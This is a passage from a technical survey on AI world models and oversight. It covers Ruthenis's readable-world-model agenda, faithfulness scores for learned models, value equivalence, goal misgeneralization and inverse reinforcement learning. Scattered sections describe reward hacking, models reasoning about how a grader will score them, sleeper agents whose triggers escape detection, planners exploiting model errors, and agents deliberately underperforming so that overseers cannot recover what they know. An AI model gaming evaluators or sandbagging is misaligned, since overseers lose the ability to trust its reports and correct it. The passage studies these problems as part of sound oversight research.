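### Would a readable world model be enough?

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes the stronger claim that being able to fully understand and edit an advanced AI's world model would be enough to align the AI with what people want, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

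The argument starts from the difficulty of giving an AI a goal about the world instead of its sensor readings. A cleaning robot rewarded when its camera shows no dirt could cover the lens. If its designers could find the concept "dirt" in its world model, they could define the goal as less dirt in the room, and covering the lens would no longer help. Ruthenis proposes training a powerful world model, finding a suitable concept in it, and then building a different agent whose goal refers to that concept. The concept could be corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) or doing what people mean by their instructions, instead of "human values", which Ruthenis suspects may be too muddled.

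This plan depends on two assumptions about advanced AI. The first is that the world model will be a separate module with a consistent format, so that researchers can decode it all at once. Ruthenis assumes this because facts from one area often matter in another. An AI that plays chess against someone while arguing with them can use what it learns from the argument to predict their moves, but only if it keeps both kinds of information in one place.

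Evidence from current networks is mixed. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered questions about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The Sokoban network also has no clear boundary between its world model and its policy.

The other assumption is that the AI will use concepts that people recognise. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners converge on many of the same concepts, such as trees and dogs, because these concepts reflect how the world is organised.

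In 2025, Ruthenis turned to building a readable world model from scratch. *Research Agenda*, the post that sets out the plan, describes a symbolic model with no agent attached, which people could consult for scientific knowledge, including solutions to alignment. Ruthenis proposes compressing a large and varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language such as Python. A short description states each shared pattern once and reuses it, which should produce layers of concepts. Writing the same model as a neural network would take a longer description, because it would have to list every parameter.

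The agenda has three parts:

1. Learn which high-level concept summarises a set of details, such as the cell that a collection of molecules forms.
2. Recognise the same concept when it appears in different details, as when a pattern moves across a grid.
3. Sort raw data into sets from which a system can learn such concepts.

The post describes the theory for the first part as well developed. Ruthenis has an informal account of the second and only preliminary ideas for the third. WorldCoder and PoE-World avoid most of this work because they receive ready-made lists of objects. The agenda includes no experiments, so its optimistic estimate of three to five years is hard to assess.

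### Objections to relying on the world model

One critic of Ruthenis's argument points out that the concepts an AI forms depend on its training. A model may contain several rough versions of a human concept, or none, so people can't simply search a finished AI for the right one. Ruthenis accepts that an AI will learn only the concepts it has a use for, giving the example of a self-driving car that ignores planes, but replies that any sufficiently advanced AI would have a use for concepts such as corrigibility. This is a prediction about future systems that present experiments can't settle.

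A model written in readable rules may also be too large for a person to read in full. PoE-World already needed 4,000 lines for one Atari game. The agenda compares the task to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. Ruthenis argues that people already cope with complexity by understanding the parts and then the whole in terms of the parts. Understanding a model this way may be enough to look up an answer or locate a concept, but it is less reassuring for a safety guarantee, which can fail because of a single missing rule.

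Another critic objects that two agents with the same world model can have very different goals. Ruthenis agrees, and replies that the model is only meant to supply the terms in which designers state the goal. This works for a planner like WorldCoder's, which uses whatever reward function it receives. It works less well for a trained policy, which can learn a different goal even when its reward is correct. One commenter suggested training the final policy entirely inside a world model that people understand, so that the policy knows nothing else. Limiting the policy's knowledge in this way would not determine its goal.

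In the agenda, Ruthenis acknowledges that the world model could be dangerous. Ruthenis considers anything strongly optimised to be inherently dangerous, even if it is not an agent, and worries that the process that builds the model could develop its own goals. Ruthenis is cautiously optimistic that an inert model is possible, but names this problem as a possible reason to cut the agenda back. Keeping agents out of the model may be difficult, because a program that accurately predicts what a capable agent will do has to work out that agent's decisions.

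## Testing whether a learned world model is faithful

A person can read a world model written as a program, but most learned world models are neural networks, so an overseer has to find out by experiment what they get right. A faithful model's predictions change over time in the same way the environment does. An agent can earn a high reward without such a model, so a high reward doesn't show that its model is faithful.

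### What a model learns to predict

A neural world model usually has an encoder and a dynamics network. The encoder turns an observation, such as a screen image, into a list of numbers called a latent state. The dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics network produces an imagined future, called a rollout. How much of that future a person can see depends on what else the model learns to predict.

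DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations, so it has a decoder that turns latent states back into images. A person can use it to watch the imagined futures in which the policy trains. According to *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), DreamerV3 also exposes its predicted rewards, its forecast of whether the episode will continue, its policy and its value function. The paper's software can compare the latent state that a model of this type predicted with the one it infers from the next image, which shows when the prediction was far off. The drawback of learning from images is that the agent may concentrate on visually rich details that are irrelevant to its task (Zenke Lab, *New paper*, 2026).

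MuZero predicts only rewards, values and good moves. It has no decoder, so a person sees only those predictions for each imagined step. TD-MPC2, a method for continuous control, also predicts reward and value without a decoder, but it learns to predict its own next latent state too.

LeWM (short for LeWorldModel) predicts only its next latent state, which is a list of numbers. This would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same latent state, so training also forces the latent states to spread out. LeWM has no reward and no policy. To use it, someone supplies an image of the goal, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted latent state is close to the goal's. Anyone who wants to learn more from the latent states than how far apart they are has to train a probe or a decoder afterwards.

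A world model's predicted future may mislead people even when they can watch it. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that over long rollouts, world models tend to continue a movement according to the geometry of motion rather than the forces that cause it. An imagined car could then follow a smooth, plausible path that no real car would take.

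### What a value-equivalent model may leave out

MuZero's narrow training has a theoretical justification, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) set out in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the Bellman operator, which takes any estimate $v$ of how good each state is and updates it by looking one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

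Here the policy $\pi$ chooses the action $A$, and the world model supplies the reward and the next state $S'$. Whether two models count as value-equivalent depends on which policies and which estimates they are compared on. Call these two sets $\Pi$ and $\mathcal{V}$. The models are value-equivalent if

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

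where $\mathcal{T}_\pi$ uses one model and $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$ the other. Adding policies or functions to these sets leaves fewer models equivalent to the real environment. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a perfect model is left.

A year later, in *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) dropped the requirement to get every function right. A model only has to give the correct value function for each policy in $\Pi$, $\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi$. When $\Pi$ contains every policy, many different models can still meet this condition, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the real environment. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on its error by this standard.

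The same paper proves that if some part of the state never affects the value, the model can predict any behaviour for that part. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward only for parcels, and the direct route to the desk knocks over a vase. Reaching the desk is worth 10 whether or not the vase is broken. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no reward for the step itself, a model that predicts a broken vase and one that predicts an intact vase both give the move a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Both models plan the same route, and training on values alone does not favour the accurate one.

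This is a problem for an overseer who suspects that the reward is misspecified. They would want to use the world model to look up consequences that the reward ignores, but a value-equivalent model need not predict those correctly. DreamerV3's training would at least encourage it to represent the vase, because it has to reconstruct the images it observes.

### Two conditions and a score

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider turned faithfulness into something that researchers can measure. Write $e(s)$ for the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$, $T(s,a)$ for the true next state, and $m$ for the dynamics network. A faithful model has to meet two conditions:

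- **Recoverability.** Different states have different latent states, so that in principle someone could work out $s$ from $e(s)$.
- **Consistency.** Predicting and then looking gives the same result as acting and then looking: $m(e(s),a) = e(T(s,a))$.

An encoder that gives every image the same latent state is consistent, but the true state cannot be recovered from it. The model described earlier failed in the opposite way, since its probes stayed accurate while its predictions went wrong. It was built by planning with the true equations of motion and adding noise to each predicted step, without changing the encoder.

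They test recoverability with probes, and consistency with a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of a recorded episode $i$, receives the actions that followed, and predicts $H$ steps ahead without seeing any more observations. The score compares its prediction, $\hat{z}_i$, with the latent state $z_i$ that the encoder produces from what really happened:

$$\text{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat{z}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2}$$

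where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the $z_i$ over all episodes. Suppose there are two episodes and the latent state is a single number. If the true values are 2 and 6 and the predictions are 3 and 5, the top sum is 2, the bottom sum is 8, and LRC is 75%. Always predicting the average gives 0%, and a model can score below that.

DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were trained on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole by moving the cart it is attached to (CartPole), and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Some models received images, and others received the true state (positions, angles and velocities).

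### High reward with poor predictions, and the reverse

These are results for CartPole:

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | One image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

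Given one image and the velocities, TD-MPC2 made thirty-step predictions that were barely better than always guessing the average, yet it earned almost as much reward as it did with the true state. Given only images, it scored 29.6% on ten-step predictions and again earned a high reward. LeWM, also given only images, scored 96.7% on ten-step predictions but earned a reward of only 151.

The claim in the paper's abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment is fair for the models that learned from images, but too strong for the rest. When given the true state, LeWM predicted almost perfectly for thirty steps and scored 757.

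One problem with images is that a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels, so 100% means the probe found nothing useful. With one frame instead of three, the error for velocity was about 130% in both TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Giving these models the velocities when they encoded the starting image cut the error to between 1% and 2% and greatly improved the rollouts. It did not help DreamerV3, whose ten-step score fell from 63.8% to 37.9%.

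They also replaced the images with the true state, passed through a fixed function that scrambled it without losing information. LeWM solved CartPole when the function had one layer and failed when it had two. A model can therefore fail to learn a good enough representation even when its input contains everything it needs.

LeWM's low reward is harder to interpret than TD-MPC2's poor rollouts. Thirty steps last less than a second, which is too short to swing the pole up, so a model could predict them accurately and still be useless for planning the whole movement. The reward also depends on the planner attached to LeWM. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that look $H$ steps ahead but carry out only the first few actions before planning again. If such a planner scores a plan by its final predicted state, it scores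 a state the agent never reaches by following that plan. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead restored performance on two tasks without changing the model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tried several planners and used the best one, and planners of the same kind worked when LeWM had the true state, so the planner alone is unlikely to explain a reward of 151.

### Training for longer predictions

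The same group has since shown that models can learn much better rollouts from images. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how fast its latent state changes, and checked its predictions over 10 to 40 steps instead of one. In one version, increasing the number of steps from one to 20 raised the one-second LRC on CartPole from 0% to 86.4%.

The one-second score averaged 96% to 98% over the three tasks, compared with 52.3% for DreamerV3 and 15.5% for TD-MPC2. The test episodes used random actions, while DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own increasingly skilled play, so the comparison may understate how well their models predict in the situations they usually reach.

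The better version of world2vec, which plans towards a goal without learning from a reward, scored 826 on the pendulum and 895 on Reacher. On CartPole it scored 232, while TD-MPC2 scored 894 out of a possible 1,000. A stricter test helps explain the low CartPole score. A prediction passes if it is closer to the latent state that really followed than to 512 others. On CartPole, a configuration with an LRC of 95.2% passed only 38.7% of the time, so a model can have a high LRC and still make errors large enough to confuse one future with another.

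Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the dynamics network with polynomial equations, which people can read, and tested this on 71 chaotic systems. They show the recovered equations beside the true ones for one of the best-predicted systems. But they needed the true states to translate the equations from the model's coordinates into physical ones, and an overseer of a real agent may not have those states.

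### When the rest of the agent covers for the model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 succeed because their policy and value networks compensate for a wrong world model. TD-MPC2, for example, normally plans about three steps ahead and uses a value network to estimate the reward after that. If the value network rates the state of a swinging pole correctly, the agent can choose good actions without predicting where the pole will be in thirty steps.

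An overseer who read the model would then misunderstand the agent. For example, if a rollout from TD-MPC2 shows the pole falling, the overseer might conclude that the agent expects or even intends to fail, when its behaviour hardly depends on that part of the rollout. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for instance by replacing the faulty model with an accurate one and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

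*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on 80 MuZero agents trained on Cart Pole, a lunar lander and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the reward those actions earned. The predictions became less accurate as the tested policy differed more from the one that had collected the training data. Value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only if the model is accurate for every deterministic policy, and MuZero's models fell well short of that.

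MuZero plays well anyway, partly because its search gives a bonus to moves that its policy network rates highly. This keeps the search close to familiar play, where the model is more accurate. An overseer who used the model to predict the results of an unusual action would be relying on it where it is less accurate.

### Model exploitation

A planner with no such restraint tends to find a model's errors. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 10, and the model scores 999 of them correctly but gives the last one 50. The model's average error is only 0.04, but the planner picks the one plan the model overvalued. A better search finds such plans more reliably.

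*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) compared an agent's performance inside a learned world model with its performance in the real game, a scene from the video game Doom in which the player has to survive monsters' fireballs for as long as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the model on random play, then trained the agent entirely inside it. In some simulated games, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from ever shooting. With the most predictable version of the model, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model and 193 in the real game, where random play averaged 210.

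They made the imagined game more random so that the trick no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the imagined score dropped to 918 and the real score rose to 1,092. The large gap between imagined and real scores before this change was a useful warning, and an overseer can look for such a gap without understanding the model. But this requires running the agent in the real environment, which the overseer may want to avoid.

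### Probes in IRIS and DIAMOND

Probes can at least show what a model represents about the present. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) applied them to two models that predict images in the games Breakout and Pong. One was IRIS, which *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced. IRIS turns each image into a few tokens, and a transformer predicts the next tokens, much as a language model predicts text. The other was DIAMOND, which creates the next image by starting from noise and gradually removing it.

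The scores below are $R^2$ on Breakout for the best layer of each model. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Game score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

We can't learn anything about the models from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the game score, because a probe on the raw pixels does as well. The results for the ball are informative. On Pong, where the screen is simpler, both models tracked the ball with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 in their best layers.

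In IRIS, though, the probe already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position on the part that turns images into tokens, and the transformer added only 0.02. Most of what the probe found was therefore a good description of the current image, made before the transformer predicted anything. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time, which a probe on single frames can't fully assess. In Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's terms, these probes test recoverability but not consistency.

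Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. The larger the shift, the more the predicted tokens changed, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang takes this as evidence that the model uses the information. But the test didn't check whether the imagined ball moved the right way, and larger shifts in many other directions might also have caused larger changes. A comparison with random directions, like the one Bush and colleagues made in Sokoban, would strengthen the evidence.

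In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked whether the response was right. They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on the pendulum and compared each with a memoriser, which finds the most similar recorded state and replays what came next. A perfectly predicted path scores 1, and predicting no movement scores 0. At ten steps, models with the standard settings scored 0.58 on average and the memoriser scored 0.28. The models were significantly better than the memoriser in six of the seven configurations. At 25 steps, no configuration was significantly better than predicting no movement.

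They then altered the latent state and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change in a simulator. An error of 1 is as bad as predicting that the alteration has no effect. At ten steps, the average error was between 1.29 and 1.61, depending on the configuration. The models had learned more than memorized paths, but they didn't respond to a push as a pendulum does. All the altered states lay outside the training data, where errors are most likely, and the method could miss dynamics that the models encode nonlinearly.

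### Probes or behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether to look for a world model inside a network or in its behavior. This disagreement grew partly out of work on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In 2023, researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the network's activations, and found that editing this internal representation of the board changed the moves the network predicted. Many took this as proof that a network can acquire a world model just by predicting sequences.

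Vafa and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), arguing that a network that really has a world model should use it when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, which it predicted well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, it didn't apply Newton's law of gravity. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat different boards as alike if they had the same legal moves. This resembles value equivalence, because the network keeps the distinctions that matter for its training objective and can lose the others.

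*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* defends evidence from a network's internals, arguing that a poor result on a behavioural test might only mean that the test failed to reveal what the network has learned. Anyone who claims that a network lacks a robust world model should therefore examine its internals or explain why the test would have revealed such a model.

That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't justify the stronger claims made from probes. A probe that reads the board shows that the network represents the current state, and the edits show that this representation affects its next move. Neither shows that the network can accurately predict how the state will change over a long series of actions. Even TD-MPC2, a model built to predict, can quickly lose accuracy over such a series.

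An overseer should weigh the evidence according to what they want to know. If they plan to rely on a world model's forecasts, the model needs to predict correctly in the situations where they will use it, so a behavioural failure there is decisive even if the right knowledge is somewhere in the network. The same failure offers little reassurance to an overseer who worries that an agent understands more than it shows, because a different prompt or a little more training might bring that knowledge out.

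## What reading one part reveals about the others

An overseer who can read only one part of an agent will want to infer the rest from it. *General agents contain world models*, by Richens and colleagues, describes three inferences of this kind, each deriving one part from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper adds a third inference, which derives a world model from a policy and its goals.

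Each of these starts from more than one part, so an overseer who has read only one must get a second from elsewhere or assume it.

### From the reward to the behaviour

Suppose the overseer knows both the reward and the environment's rules. The value of the best possible behaviour then satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In a small environment, a computer can solve this by starting from any guess for $V^*$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values settle. The best action in each state is the one that gives the maximum. If several actions tie, the reward doesn't determine which of them to choose. Ties can also arise in language-model training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

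The calculation describes a perfect optimiser, whereas a trained agent has only learned to do well in the situations it met during training. The difference can be large, as in the game CoinRun, where an agent starts at the left of a randomly generated level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the far right, generally ignoring the coin.

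The reward was correct, and someone who read it would have predicted the agents' behaviour in training but not in the test. In every training level, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test. Agents trained without those levels still collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would by chance, so they had learned some attraction to it.

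The reward also doesn't show which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Other agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

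Reading the value function would not have corrected the prediction in CoinRun. The critic, the part of these actor-critic agents that estimates values, gave its highest estimates near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The team then made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values just to the left of the wall, but the agent continued through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although both had trained on the same reward.

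Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gave a general reason to expect such results in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

A high return $G$ makes the action more likely, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The agent doesn't have to observe or represent $G$. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and in CoinRun a tendency to move right led to the coin every time. Turner concluded that people shouldn't assume that an agent will want the reward it was trained on, or that it will try to take control of the mechanism that delivers it.

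One reply to Turner's argument is that some agents, such as decision-time planners, do aim at reward. Turner later added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Another reply is that even a model-free agent could learn to aim at its reward, because an agent that understands its grader can do well on many tasks by working for the grade. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on apparently harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something separate from the task. Activation readings from Claude Mythos Preview also support this reply, since they included unwritten reasoning about how a grader would score the model. Turner's argument therefore shows that an agent need not pursue reward, but it doesn't rule out that an agent could.

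### From the behaviour to the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. The basic difficulty, which Ng and Russell noted in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

Rewards that are not trivial can be just as hard to tell apart. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its potential, and add a term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

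$$R' = R + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot at a door can go straight to a desk or reach it through the kitchen. Reaching the desk is worth 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Let the potentials be 2 for the door, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the desk, where the task ends.

| Route | Original return | New rewards | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the desk | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Through the kitchen | 0.9 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, then 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 | 7 − 8.1 = −1.1 |

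Both returns fall by 2, the potential of the door, because later steps cancel every other potential. Going straight is therefore still better by 0.1. Someone who watched an optimal robot couldn't tell which of the two rewards it had, and someone who read only the second reward might think the robot's designers wanted it to visit the kitchen. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment's rules, and that no other added term has this guarantee.

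*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of data leave. Optimal Q-values leave less than an optimal policy does, because the policy shows only which action is best, not by how much. If the overseer also knows the transition function, they can calculate the reward exactly from the Q-values.

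Ambiguity like that in the kitchen example matters little to an overseer who wants to predict behaviour, since both rewards lead to the same choices everywhere. The ambiguity in CoinRun is more serious. "Get the coin" and "go right" explain the training behaviour equally well but predict different behaviour once the coin is moved. In earlier work cited by Langosco and colleagues, Amin and Singh distinguish these two kinds of ambiguity and call the CoinRun kind experimental unidentifiability. An overseer can reduce it by watching the agent in environments where the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour.

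Langosco and colleagues also showed how to infer a goal from such a test in a small grid world. Their method uses an agent's path to estimate the probability that it was heading for some square rather than following a policy with no goal. When the goal moved and the agent went to the goal's old location, that probability was 0.9999. When a different agent got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was only 0.07. The method can consider every possible goal because the grid has few squares. The team concedes that in large environments, choosing plausible goals is hard and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible.

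Inferring a goal also requires knowing what the agent believes. A robot that turns left may want something on the left, or may wrongly expect to find what it wants there. Human feedback raises the same problem. In one case, evaluators watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. If designers take that approval at face value, they reward putting the hand in front of the ball. If they know what the evaluators believed, they can credit the approval to grasping instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proves that a correct model of evaluators' beliefs recovers what they value, up to some remaining ambiguity. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

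### A reward recovered from a language model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They need only samples of answers from the model before and after training, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_E$. If training reached the best policy under the usual penalty for drifting, whose strength is $\beta$, the formula for that policy can run backwards:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

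The constant may differ between prompts. In the earlier example, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raised the share of answers that agreed with a mistaken user from 20% to 40%. The odds rose from 0.25 to 0.67, and the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied by 0.5, is 0.49. The reward actually favoured agreement by 0.5, and the difference is due to rounding. An overseer who doesn't know $\beta$ can recover the reward only up to a scale factor.

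Samples alone aren't enough to calculate these probabilities, so the method trains a separate network to score answers. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the original, and the network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. A sparse autoencoder then divides the score into contributions from individual features. The method identifies features linked to reward hacking by looking for those that contribute an unusually large amount to the scores of known hacked answers.

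The team tested this on three kinds of reward hacking, including a preference for long answers and excessive refusal. The recovered scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher. New models trained on the recovered rewards won half of their comparisons with the original trained models, to within two percentage points. Precision in detecting hacked answers was above 90%.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards fit the same policy. They look for a reward that explains how training changed the model, even if it isn't the one used in training. This is useful to an overseer, who may care more about what the model learned than about the reward its developers wrote. But comparing the models before and after training doesn't reveal a preference that the original model already had and that training left alone. A sleeper agent would also look normal unless the sample included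 its trigger. And the search for hacking features needs examples of the hack, so it explains faults that someone has already noticed.

### From the behaviour to the world model

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct its environment. Their agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, then take this action there". A goal may offer alternatives, and its depth, the number of steps, is at most $n$. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

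In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it with probability 0.7, and the overseer wants to recover this number from the agent's behaviour. The agent has to push the door ten times. Before starting, it chooses whether success will mean that the door opens at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

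| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | More than $k$ |
| 6 | 35% | More than $k$ |
| 7 | 62% | At most $k$ |

A good agent switches its choice between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, which suggests a probability near 0.7. The overseer doesn't have to watch it push the door even once. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the whole transition function, with an error of at most

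$$\big|\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ on the right is the true probability. Take an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 101. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without having learned that a rare accident is possible, and an overseer may care about that accident most.

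The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other and see which state it is in. The agent must also choose its actions without randomness. The result also depends on how many steps the agent's goals take, since Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for goals it must reach in the next step even though the transition probabilities can't be learned from its policy. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which controls a room's temperature by switching the heating on or off at a set point and needs no model of the room.

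Real agents fail completely at some goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such agents. Richens and colleagues tested agents like this in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. In practice, the model's accuracy depended on how well the agent did on average.

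### Extensions to agents that see less

Two papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments the agent only partly observes. It also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals.

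*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent do well on every goal with a limit on its average shortfall. When the agent can see the full state, the result again gives an approximate transition function, but part of the error depends on the average shortfall and does not vanish as goals get deeper.

When the agent cannot see the full state, different hidden rules can produce the same behaviour, so an overseer can't always recover the rules. Nayebi proves what the agent has to remember. Suppose a robot faces a closed door and earlier heard it either lock or unlock. The door looks the same in both cases, but the robot should bet on the door opening only if it heard the door unlock. If its memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it must do badly in at least one, so a robot that does well in both must remember which sound it heard.

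Such bets show only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. An agent that gives the door a 60% chance of opening bets the same way as one that gives it 90%. To recover the probability, the overseer can have the agent choose between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of $\bar{\delta}$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar{\delta} + 1/(4K^2)$. Ten lotteries and a shortfall of 1% give 0.0225, or a typical error of up to 0.15. That would distinguish a likely event from an unlikely one but be too imprecise for most safety estimates.

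*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that observe only their own history and are not explicitly told the task. Any knowledge they have of the environment must then be in memory, and it can be decoded only under additional conditions.

These theorems show that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The procedure for extracting it also recovers the environment's real rules, not necessarily what the agent believes about them. Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure would recover the agent's beliefs if it acted consistently with its own world model. An agent that deliberately underperforms would violate both that assumption and the theorems' assumption that it is competent, so an overseer who queries it this way has no guarantee that the answers reflect what it knows.

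### From the values to the world model

Q-values contain more detail than a policy because they show how good each action is, as well as which is best. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues worked on a way to extract a world model from Q-values. The obstacle is that different world models can produce the same values, which is called value equivalence.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and discounts by $\gamma = 0.9$ per step, so it values a state $d$ steps from the goal at $0.9^d$. An action leads either to state X or to state Y, each two steps from the goal and so worth 0.81. The action's Q-value is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ in both cases, so it doesn't reveal which state the action leads to. Now suppose the agent has also learned to reach a second goal, one step from X and three from Y.

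| Goal | Value of X | Value of Y | Q-value if the action leads to X | Q-value if it leads to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

A Q-value of 0.81 for the second goal shows that the action leads to X. If chance decides the outcome, a value between 0.656 and 0.81 gives the probability of each. With more possible next states, the overseer needs more goals, because each goal $g$ provides one equation:

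$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

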